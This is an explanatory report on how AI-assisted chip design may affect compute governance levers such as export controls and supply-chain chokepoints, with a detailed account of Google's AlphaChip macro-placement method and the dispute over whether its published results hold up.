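# AI-assisted chip design and its effect on compute governance levers

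## How AI chips are made and where governments can intervene

"Compute" means the hardware and processing power that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for this work. Compute governance is a government's attempt to steer AI by tracking, allocating or restricting this hardware. The United States already limits exports of its fastest AI chips, several countries subsidise chip factories, and some pay for public computing centres. A lever is any measure that a government can apply to compute, such as an export licence, a production record or a monitoring requirement.

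AI-assisted chip design is the use of machine learning to help make AI chips. Companies now use it to arrange a chip's parts, write and check its circuits, and tune the factories. If this makes design cheap, more firms and countries could produce AI chips, which would weaken any governance lever that relies on there being few designers. If design improves but factories stay scarce, whoever controls the factories may gain. Which of these happens depends on how chips are made.

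### From specification to finished chip

Suppose a company wants a new chip for training AI models. Its engineers will work mostly in electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software for designing and checking chips. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, describe the whole route, which in outline runs like this:

1. Product planners write a specification: what the chip must do, with targets for performance, power and area (PPA), the usual measures of a design's quality.
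2. Architects divide the chip into blocks, such as arithmetic units and on-chip memory, and decide how data moves between them.
3. Engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does on each clock cycle.
4. Other engineers carry out verification, checking by simulation and mathematical proof that the RTL does what the specification says.
5. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
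6. In floorplanning, engineers decide where the large blocks go, among them the macros, which are big pre-designed units such as memory arrays.
7. Placement software finds a spot for each of the millions of small cells that remain.
8. Routing software draws the metal wires that connect everything.
9. In sign-off, engineers run final checks with trusted tools to show that the layout meets its timing targets and the factory's manufacturing rules.
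10. At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for outside designers.
11. The foundry makes a set of masks, which work like stencils for light, and prints the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer.
12. A memory maker stacks memory dies on top of one another to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the logic in an AI chip.
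13. A packaging plant mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and the parts become one working chip.

In practice the steps overlap and loop back. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how tightly the layout steps depend on one another. The floorplan limits where the cells can go, the placement of the cells determines how much room the wires have, and congestion that appears only at routing can send engineers back to move the blocks.

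Most of the time spent designing a chip goes into verification, which means checking the design for errors. For chips at the 7, 5 or 3 nm process node (a node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer), *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that the work from RTL to tape-out takes 12 to 24 months. Verification takes 8 to 15 of those months, around 65% of the design time, and synthesis and layout take 4 to 7. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI systems for chip design, puts verification at over 60%. Companies accept this because errors are expensive to fix later. One set of masks costs about $40 million, and a respin (a new attempt after a faulty chip) costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. Respins are common. According to Siemens figures in TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S.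 Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025), a news item from a market-research firm, 14% of tape-outs succeed the first time, down from 24% two years earlier. An AI method that speeds up only layout therefore affects only about 30% of the schedule.

Designers also need a process design kit, which only the foundry can provide. This package of files gives EDA tools the details of what a particular factory can make, including how far apart the wires must sit, how fast each cell switches and how much the transistors vary. Wong and colleagues describe a strict order of access, all of it under non-disclosure agreements. Customers such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD see early versions three or more years before production. Ordinary customers get theirs later, and a university may get a partial kit years after the process has matured. The only fully open-source production kit is for SkyWater's 130 nm process, which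 is more than 20 years old. So even an AI system that designed flawless chips would have to start from a foundry's kit, and the foundry would normally know its customer well before a layout arrived. Proposals for screening designs at the foundry build on this early contact.

Language models entered this process recently. A design agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that plans design tasks and runs EDA tools itself. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han et al., 2026) surveys 115 such systems: one from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. According to the survey, an agent's output has to satisfy the next tool or engineer in line. For example, if an agent rewrites a netlist and a checker cannot prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one, the layout team rejects it. Chip design has many automatic checks like this, which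 probably helps explain why agents have spread through it so fast.

### Why compute is governable

The standard argument for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the inputs to AI (compute, data, algorithms and skilled people) and picks compute as the one a government could realistically monitor or restrict, because of four properties.

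Large AI training clusters are detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a data centre of that size needs permits, land and a large power connection. However, an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not show what the computers are doing.

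Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them. Ideas are not excludable in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Unlike an idea, a chip also has finite throughput, so two users cannot both use all of it at once.

Quantifiability is simpler. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and bandwidth, but they cannot measure the talent in a laboratory that way.

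The last property is a concentrated supply chain. AI chips pass through several chokepoints, which are steps held by so few firms that controlling the firms controls the step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with nuclear technology. Each good on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

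Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but don't rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any. They count chip design among the concentrated steps of the supply chain, since Nvidia then had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors. But design is concentrated mostly because it depends on experienced people and software, the kinds of input they rate as hard to govern, whereas a foundry depends on a very large building full of machines. If AI can do some of the work of these experienced people, concentration could fall soonest in design.

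Sastry and colleagues argue that these four properties let governments use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI and with how much hardware. An international chip registry would help, as would requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, whether by subsidising university researchers or by keeping fast chips from a rival state. Enforcement means being able to respond when a developer breaks the rules. A government might cut off a company's chip supply, and some of the more speculative designs would block a large training run unless several parties had approved it. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring threatens privacy, control over chips concentrates power, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

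Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that existing AI chips are hard to track because smuggled chips leave no formal records and states may hide hardware in military sites. New production is considerably easier to track because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett thinks a new manufacturing method that doesn't need giant factories is unlikely in the near term, since new processes have historically taken decades to mature. That history may be a weaker guide if AI also speeds up the research behind new processes.

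### How concentrated each step is

Concentration varies a lot from one step to the next. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the layers of the AI supply chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

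The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. For design tools, TrendForce gives 2024 shares of 31% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens, which produce Akimitsu's figure of 2,030 (961 + 900 + 169). Akimitsu leaves out the smaller vendors that hold the remaining 26%, so the true value is a little higher. TrendForce's 2025 forecast, with Cadence at 32% and Synopsys at 30%, gives 2,093. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A market of about five equal-sized firms would have the same score as Akimitsu's figure (10,000 / 2,030).

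Akimitsu's values, as of July 2026, are:

| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% in three firms | 1,410 |
| Design tools (EDA) | 74% in three firms | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% in the largest of three firms | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% in TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% in ASML | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic manufacturing | 92% in Taiwan | none given |
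| AI accelerators | 86% in one firm | none given |

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is the largest foundry, and ASML is the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuit patterns. Where Akimitsu gives only the largest market share, squaring it gives a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. That minimum is 8,464 for leading-edge manufacturing, if Taiwan counts as a single holder, and 7,396 for accelerators. By this measure, design tools are by far the least concentrated step in making a chip.

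That ranking probably understates concentration in the design-tool market. Kundojjala and colleagues put the three big vendors above 85%, though they count a wider range of products. The more serious problem is how the market is defined. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative only when the market's boundary sits where substitution is hard, and an engineer cannot substitute a layout program for a timing checker. Kundojjala and colleagues give Synopsys 84 to 85% of synthesis and over 90% of sign-off timing analysis. Siemens' Calibre, which checks layouts against the factory's rules, has over 85% of its category. Squaring those shares gives about 7,000 to 8,100, and the top of that range is as high as the figure for packaging. The market as a whole is about as concentrated as one with five equal competitors, but a few tools within it are close to monopolies. Foundries also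 specify which sign-off tools their customers must use.

The packaging and manufacturing figures also have weaknesses. Akimitsu defines the packaging market as CoWoS, TSMC's own process, which partly explains TSMC's high share. Still, the research group Epoch AI notes that conventional packaging cannot match the wiring density that modern AI chips need. The 92% manufacturing figure for Taiwan rests on research from 2021, and leading-edge manufacturing has advanced since then. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But the overall market has changed little so far. Counterpoint Research gave TSMC 73% of foundry sales in that quarter, and Focus Taiwan reported that Samsung's share slipped to 5.9% in the second quarter.

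### Four questions about AI in chip design

What AI-assisted design does to these levers comes down to four questions, and one system can get a yes on some and a no on others:

1. Does AI let fewer or less experienced people design a competitive AI chip?
2. Does it reduce dependence on controlled design tools?
3. Does it get more computing out of a given factory, or improve the factory?
4. Does it make chips harder to count, classify or monitor?

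AI can automate some chip design work, but replacing the engineers needed to design a competitive chip is harder. OpenLayout, a system built by Li and colleagues, uses a team of AI agents to lay out circuits with commercial tools. Running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, now a generation old, it reached a pass rate of 84.4% on its developers' own benchmark, against 18.9% for the same model working alone. But the benchmark's circuits are much smaller than a leading AI chip. The largest has about 1.5 million cells, while AMD's MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors across 12 logic dies. Newcomers may also get no closer to established firms, which may use the labour AI frees to design bigger chips. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. If newcomers do catch up, officials will have more designers to monitor, though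 every designer will still need a foundry, memory and packaging.

Chip design software is a governance lever because three US and European vendors sell most of it, and the US government has already used it against Chinese customers. For now, many AI agents operate these tools rather than replace them. OpenLayout enters commands in Cadence's layout program, and the commercial agents that Liu and colleagues list come from the vendors themselves (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens). Such agents make the vendors' software more valuable, and anyone who loses access to the software also loses the agents' help. AI would reduce dependence on these vendors if it helped programmers write replacement tools or helped engineers get acceptable results from weaker ones. A modern chip designed entirely without the controlled tools, then accepted and manufactured by a foundry, would be evidence of this.

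A factory can produce more computing power through better chip designs or better manufacturing. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a layout that takes 5% less area yields about 5% more chips per wafer, and a well-tuned process wastes fewer of them. Export controls limit a country's supply of computing power, but a more productive factory raises that supply without importing new machines. A finished AI chip also needs HBM and packaging, so extra logic dies are useful only if those are available. Epoch AI calls logic, HBM and packaging the main bottlenecks in AI chip production. It also found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A smaller die therefore might not get Nvidia many extra chips, although a better design could still make each chip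 faster. The same saving in area could matter a good deal to a country whose own factories produce few advanced wafers.

Counting is the hardest of these activities for AI to disrupt, since every chip needs a piece of a wafer and the foundry knows how many wafers it has processed. Classification looks more fragile. US export rules sort AI chips by total processing performance, a rating of computing speed, and by performance density, which is that rating divided by the chip area the rules count. If AI makes redesign quick, a company might fit a new version under a revised limit before officials can revise it again. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also each have their own line of AI chips, and a dozen custom designs are harder for a regulator to compare than one vendor's catalogue. AI could either help or hinder monitoring. Engineers have to design and verify a mechanism that reports a chip's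 location or use like any other circuit, so cheaper verification would make it cheaper to include. But the same tools could help someone else find a flaw that lets them disable it.

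## AlphaChip: how Google's system lays out a chip and what Google reported

AlphaChip is a Google system that decides where the macros go on a chip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Google has used it since 2020 on its own AI accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), making it one of the earliest cases of AI helping to design AI hardware. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who later founded a chip design company, led the work. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) was the first public account, and *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), published in *Nature*, is the fullest. Google made the code public in 2022, then released trained weights and gave the method its present name in 2024. Other researchers dispute the results, and most of the supporting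 evidence comes from Google.

### Why macro placement is hard

Engineers lay out a large chip one block at a time, and a single block can hold a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Every macro needs a position that keeps the wires short, leaves the routing software enough room and lets signals arrive on time. These aims conflict. For example, pushing two memory arrays together shortens the wires between them but may block the path to a third.

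Placing 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells allows 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 arrangements, which is more than 10<sup>2,500</sup>. Mirhoseini and colleagues compare this with about 10<sup>360</sup> positions in Go. Size alone doesn't make the problem hard, since ordinary software places millions of standard cells quite well. It can treat each cell as a point with no area, express total wirelength as a smooth function of the positions, and keep shifting cells in whatever direction shortens the wires. Macros are too big to treat as points. They can't overlap, and moving one may mean moving several others.

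Engineers also have to evaluate each layout with a commercial EDA tool, which places the standard cells around the macros and estimates timing and congestion. One evaluation can take up to 72 hours. At that speed an engineer can try only a few layouts a week, and finding a good one can take months.

### Building a layout one macro at a time

Google's method first simplifies the circuit by using a standard program to group its millions of cells into a few thousand clusters. The simplified circuit is a graph in which each macro or cluster is a node and an edge joins nodes that exchange signals. An edge has a weight of 1 if no registers (circuits that store a value from one clock cycle to the next) lie between its two nodes. The weight halves with each register and is zero if there are more than four.

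A graph neural network then turns this graph into numbers that a program can learn from. It first converts each node's type, width, height and position into a list of 32 numbers. In every round, it recalculates each edge from the two nodes at its ends, then each node from the average of its edges. After a few rounds, a node's numbers also reflect components several connections away. Mirhoseini and colleagues noticed that the trained system tends to place macros close together when they handle the same stream of data. They guessed that the averaging gives those macros similar numbers, so the system makes similar choices for them.

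The program then lays a grid over the block, about 30 cells by 30 in the published experiments, and places the macros one at a time from largest to smallest. For each macro, a mask rules out any grid cell where the macro would overlap another one or push the local density above 60%. A second network (the policy network) assigns probabilities to the remaining cells, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities. After placing all the macros, the program positions the clusters of standard cells with a simple physical model, in which connected clusters pull on each other like springs and overlapping ones push apart.

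The system calculates a reward only at this point. Every earlier step earns zero, so a bad layout of 200 macros gets a single low score, with no indication of which choices caused it. To help work out which choices deserve credit, a third network estimates the final score from a half-finished layout. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, then makes a choice more likely if the layout turned out better than the estimate, and less likely if it turned out worse. It also limits the size of each change so that one lucky layout doesn't change the policy too much. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, still count the end-only reward as a weakness, and some later systems score each macro as they place it.

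Pre-training most distinguishes the method from older placement software, which starts from scratch on each new block. Google first trained the graph network to predict the scores of 10,000 existing layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. It then trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks and fine-tuned it on each new block for up to six hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor core with 133 macros, the pre-trained system settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one without pre-training. Results also improved as the training set grew from 2 to 5 to 20 blocks. These comparisons all use the system's own score, so they show that pre-training makes the search faster but not how much it improves the finished block.

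### The score that stands in for a finished chip

The ideal reward would be the commercial tool's verdict on power, timing and area. But the system needs tens of thousands of example layouts to learn, and the 2020 paper reports that evaluating one design takes the tool many hours and sometimes more than a day. At a day each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take 27 years. Google therefore uses a proxy cost, an estimate that a computer can produce in a fraction of a second:

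$$\text{proxy cost} = W + \lambda C + \gamma D$$

Here W is wirelength, C is congestion, D is density, and λ and γ are weights that people choose. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, so a lower cost means a higher reward.

The wirelength term relies on a very old shortcut. For each net (a set of points that one signal connects), the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the points, and adds its width to its height:

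$$\mathrm{HPWL} = (x_{\max} - x_{\min} + 1) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min} + 1)$$

A net with points at (2, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 9) therefore counts as (5 − 2 + 1) + (9 − 3 + 1) = 11 grid units. The program adds up these lengths over all the nets, with a correction for nets with many points, and scales the total. To measure congestion, it routes every net along a simple fixed path, compares the wiring in each grid cell with the space available, and averages the worst 10% of cells. Density measures how tightly the components fill the grid.

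Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give a concrete case. They trained Google's public code from scratch on a 45 nm version of Ariane, with both weights at 0.5. The layout scored 0.102 for wirelength, 0.518 for density and 0.973 for congestion:

$$0.102 + 0.5 \times 0.518 + 0.5 \times 0.973 = 0.848$$

Congestion accounts for 57% of that total and wirelength for only 12%. The 2021 paper set both weights to 0.01. With those weights, wirelength would be about 87% of the cost for the same three values, although the two versions may not scale their terms in the same way. The weights therefore strongly affect what the system optimises.

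The formula does not include timing or power. Google relies on short wires to improve both, which is reasonable because a longer wire takes more energy to switch and delays the signal. But proxy cost is only loosely related to timing and power. In the same tests, a human expert's layout of Ariane had a proxy cost of 1.164, 37% worse than the machine's. After Cheng and colleagues ran both layouts through the full commercial flow, each used 832 milliwatts and their total wirelengths were within 1% of each other. The expert's layout was much better on timing, with late signals missing their deadlines by a total of 47 nanoseconds, compared with 119 for the machine's.

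An earlier study by the same group measured how closely proxy cost tracked the final results on this design. The correlation was 0.26 for wirelength and 0.05 for both power and total timing shortfall (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that machine learning often works with weak proxies, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. They add that Google built the method for 7 nm and newer processes, so its weights probably need adjusting at 45 nm. The second point seems stronger. Even so, with a proxy this weak, the layout with the lowest proxy cost may not make the best chip, and Google still uses a commercial tool to judge the finished layouts.

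The proxy also omits factors that experienced engineers care about, such as spare room around each macro and power delivery. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers still don't know how such factors combine to determine a chip's final quality. They trained a model on 50 layouts that human experts had helped to make and used it as the reward, instead of writing a better formula.

### What Google measured

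The main evidence in the 2021 paper is a test on five TPU blocks that the system had not trained on. Google compared its method with RePlAce, then a leading academic placement program, and with its own engineers' layouts for the previous TPU. The team fixed each set of macro positions and had a commercial tool place the standard cells. In the table below, the percentages show how Google's method differed from the engineers' layout (a minus sign means less, which is better). The last column shows how many picoseconds (trillionths of a second) late the slowest signal arrived.

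| Block | Circuit area | Power | Wirelength | Worst overrun, engineers | Worst overrun, Google's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% | 136 | 84 |
| 2 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% | 75 | 59 |
| 3 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% | 58 | 52 |
| 5 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% | 107 | 68 |

Google described its layouts as superior or comparable to human work, and "comparable" is usually the more accurate word for these five blocks. The method reduced the worst timing overrun on all five, but the engineers' layouts had a lower total overrun across all late signals on blocks 2, 3 and 5. Google's layouts used 3.8% less power across the five blocks, but most of that saving came from block 2, and without it the saving is about 1%.

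Speed is the clearer advantage. The engineers had spent several months on their layouts, while the system took at most six hours per block, after its 48 hours of pre-training. For a real TPU, Google added a step that adjusted the macros' orientation, and the whole run took eight hours on average.

RePlAce was faster still, taking under an hour on one processor, and it produced shorter wires than Google's method on three of the five blocks. But Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because they missed the limits on timing or congestion. They also tried simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. After 18 hours, its layouts still had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion on average than those their method produced in six.

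Google hasn't disclosed the designs of the five blocks, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The engineers' figures came from the TPU team, which may have used a slightly different version of the tool. The measurements were taken before detailed routing, when some problems had yet to show up.

Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020 that covered 20 TPU blocks and included two leading commercial placement programs. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts without knowing their source, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also ranked first more often than the human experts. This test was better designed than the published comparison because the judges couldn't favour the company's own method. But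 Google reported the results only four years later and did not name the programs, because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

### From TPU v5e to the eighth generation

Goldie and colleagues report that the first chip to use AlphaChip layouts, TPU v5e, taped out in August 2020 with 10 of them. TPU v5p followed in September 2021 with 15, and Trillium, the sixth generation, taped out in October 2022 with 25. In March 2024 Google adopted seven for Axion, a general-purpose processor for its data centres. A chip has dozens of blocks, so 25 layouts would be a large part of Trillium, though perhaps not most of it.

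Google also reported growing wirelength savings over its own engineers' layouts. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, a news report, gives averages of 3.2% for the 10 blocks in TPU v5e and 6.2% for the 25 in Trillium. These averages cover only blocks where Google used the AI layout. If the TPU team kept its own layout wherever that was better, the average saving for all blocks would be lower.

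There is some evidence from outside Google. According to Google DeepMind's 2024 post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the Taiwanese phone chip designer MediaTek extended the method to speed up work on its most advanced chips and improve their power, performance and area. Maginative's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaChip Has Secretly Transformed Microchip Design with AI* identifies these as the Dimensity chips used in some Samsung phones. MediaTek found the approach worth building on, but its statement of support, which mentions combining the technique with the industry's best practices, gives no measurements of how much the method helped.

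Those tape-outs are all several years old, and Google has since added to the list. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, a post on Google's blog, Marini (2025) writes that AlphaChip produced layouts for three TPU generations in a row, ending with Ironwood, the seventh generation. Marini doesn't give a block count or a wirelength figure, so it is hard to tell whether AlphaChip's share of the chip kept growing.

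Google moved to its eighth generation of TPUs in 2026. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* emphasises decisions made well before layout. For example, engineers sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to hold the working data a reasoning model keeps while it writes an answer.

### How much a better layout is worth

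Those early decisions probably matter far more to a chip's speed than the position of its macros. Marini reports that Ironwood performs more than four times as well per chip as the previous generation. By comparison, if a better layout saved 4% of a chip's power, roughly the total in Google's table, and engineers used all of that saving to raise speed, the chip would run at most about 4% faster. A 6% cut in wirelength would probably save less than 6% of the chip's power, since the transistors use energy too.

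The layouts would also do little to increase the number of chips per wafer. The "area" in Google's table is the area of the circuits, and the system works inside a block whose outline the engineers have already fixed. Saving circuit area therefore doesn't shrink the die unless they redraw the outline.

The labour saving is modest for a company that already designs chips. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected the method to save thousands of hours of human effort per generation. A full-time engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so that is about a year's work for a few engineers. Fast layout could also let architects test more ideas, because they could see within hours how a proposed block would fit on silicon. That might eventually be worth more than the shorter wires, but Google hasn't published a measurement of it.

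A newcomer would gain less, because AlphaChip covers only one step and depends on commercial tools for the steps before and after it. In Google's process, one such tool produced the netlist, and another placed the standard cells and evaluated the result. For the TPU described in 2021, an outside company then did the detailed routing and built the network that distributes the clock signal. So the method has done little to reduce a designer's dependence on the EDA vendors or the foundry.

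Export controls can no longer restrict access to the method. Google checked its code against the export rules before publishing it, and anyone can now download the code and the trained weights. Chinese researchers are also developing their own versions. Chen and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, ran some of their tests entirely on OpenROAD, a free set of layout tools. The circuits in those tests are far smaller than a modern AI chip, but no American vendor could have stopped those tests by withdrawing a licence.

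## The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Critics accept that Google used AlphaChip layouts in its own chips, but they dispute the method's best-known claim, that reinforcement learning lays out a chip block better than engineers and older software can. If the claim is right, Google had a design capability that other companies couldn't easily match, but if a technique from the 1980s works as well, AlphaChip changes very little about who can design an AI chip.

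### The draft Google declined to publish

The first objections came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher whose team was checking the method, says he raised concerns in October 2020, eight months before *Nature* published the paper. He and five co-authors reported their own tests in *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. One of those co-authors, the placement software specialist Igor Markov, describes their findings in *The False Dawn* (2023).

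The team gave both methods the same computing power. It also improved the simulated annealing program that Google had used for comparison, mainly by letting it make two more kinds of change to a layout. The improved program usually found better layouts than reinforcement learning, in less time. On 17 public IBM circuits used as a test set since 2004, Google's method needed roughly 20% more wire than older methods. On one of them it needed 60% more than RePlAce, the academic program in Google's own comparison. Markov attributes this to Google's grid, because putting the centre of each macro in a grid cell spreads small macros apart and stretches the wires between them. The IBM circuits are packed tightly with macros of many sizes, which makes them a hard test for a method with a coarse grid, probably harder than a typical TPU block.

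In February 2022, Google refused to publish the draft. An internal committee concluded that its claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Goldie and colleagues add that they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better reinforcement learning results than the draft reported, enough to beat the draft's improved annealing. Chatterjee alleges in his lawsuit that the committee's chairs reported to Jeff Dean, the most senior author of the *Nature* paper. Some of the tests used secret TPU blocks, so outsiders can't check which team ran the method properly on those blocks.

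Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued for wrongful dismissal, alleging fraud and scientific misconduct. The Register's *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope* (2023) repeats an allegation that Google used the paper to help attract a $120 million cloud deal. A California judge let the case go ahead in August 2023, and the two sides settled in May 2024 without any court ruling on the science. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The fraud allegation is still unproven, and the technical question doesn't depend on it.

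### A reviewer changes his mind

Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote the accompanying commentary. He was enthusiastic, and Nature Asia quotes him as expecting automated design methods to help keep Moore's law going, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. He also expected the industry to try to replicate the work, and he later tried to replicate it himself.

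Kahng's group had difficulty reproducing Google's method because Google had published only some of what the group needed. Communications of the ACM (2023), a computing magazine, reports that the release left out the simulated annealing program and a file converter. Google also supplied two important functions only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read. The group spent months rebuilding the missing parts, with help from Google engineers. In March 2023 it reported that human experts and simulated annealing beat Google's method in most of the cases it tried.

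*Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 saying that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. Kahng withdrew his commentary around the same time, saying that new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

In his preprint, Markov combined the Stronger Baselines draft with the San Diego results and called the *Nature* paper's integrity "substantially undermined". He also pointed to a 2023 research contest on macro placement, with 198 hidden test designs, in which the top six teams all used conventional optimisation without machine learning. The contest is weak evidence about AlphaChip, though, since Google didn't enter and the scoring penalised any placement that took more than ten minutes.

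*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues say its editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal published an addendum with more detail on the method and removed the warning, and Google released the trained weights. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), a version of Markov's critique published afterwards in *Communications of the ACM*, argued that the addendum had answered none of the main concerns. *Nature* stood by the paper, but its investigation was not a replication, and nobody outside Google had reproduced the main result.

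### Objections to the San Diego test

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published their reply in November 2024. Much of it criticizes the 2023 San Diego test, and their main complaint is that the group hadn't run the method as described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues, who include Kahng, then repeated the work with new settings. The table lists the four main technical objections and the group's changes. A collector is a program that builds trial layouts for the system to learn from, and an iteration is one round of collecting layouts and updating the networks.

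| Objection | 2023 test | Updated test (text of November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also fine-tuned Google's released weights |
| Too little computing power | 26 collectors, 8 GPUs (Google used 512 and 16) | 256 collectors, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped early | 200 iterations | 400 iterations, with repeat runs if training failed |
| Old process nodes | 45 nm and 12 nm | Added two sets of 7 nm tests |

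Goldie and colleagues were partly right to object that the 2023 test skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, on a version that had never seen a game. The San Diego group answered that it had followed Google's documentation, which said that training from scratch gave results comparable to the paper's or better, and that Google couldn't yet share the pre-trained model. The group later tested the released weights on BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros. Fine-tuning them gave 31% less wire than training from scratch at 45 nm and 22% less at 7 nm, so the 2023 test had understated what the method could do. On the smaller Ariane core, the weights made little difference and didn't shorten the training, although Google engineers had reported elsewhere that starting from scratch takes five times as long.

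Google also recommends that companies pre-train on their own blocks, as The Decoder notes. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a small scale, using seven variants of Ariane with the layout flipped or the connection points moved, and got worse results than with Google's weights. Seven variants of one circuit are a poor substitute for a company's library of past designs, so the recommendation remains mostly untested.

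The objection about computing power looks weaker. Google engineers had written that extra collectors speed up training without changing the final quality, and the San Diego group used the batch size they recommended. The group's hardware ran about 2.6 times slower than Google's, so it compensated with longer runs. The best evidence that the setup worked comes from Google's public test case, a 7 nm version of Ariane. The best run in Google's repository has a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The San Diego group got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with the released weights.

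Google's complaint about early stopping was fair for the 2023 test, where the training curves for several circuits had clearly not converged. But with twice as many iterations, training from scratch still failed on the largest circuit at 7 nm. Sometimes one run succeeded and another failed on the same machine with the same settings, and the group doesn't know why.

The objection about old nodes is still partly valid. Below about 10 nm, factories often print a single layer of wiring in several passes, and congestion appears at lower densities than on older processes. One set of 7 nm tests uses a free academic design kit that doesn't belong to any foundry. The other uses Google's public Ariane files, which lack the timing and layout data for a full run, so the group could measure only estimated wirelength and proxy cost. No outsider has yet measured AlphaChip's effect on power and timing with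 a foundry's kit at 7 nm or below.

Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare their method with a commercial placer released years later. Cadence has offered the placer since 2019. The San Diego group ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on Ariane at 7 nm, and even the oldest produced a layout with 13% less wire than AlphaChip did with the released weights.

### Positions borrowed from a commercial tool

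Google's use of cell positions from a commercial tool turned out to matter less than it first seemed. Google used rough positions from a Synopsys tool to even out the sizes of its standard-cell clusters, and the *Nature* paper didn't mention this. The San Diego group's 2023 paper reported that using such positions improved wirelength by up to 10%. Markov concluded that Google's results had depended on a commercial product.

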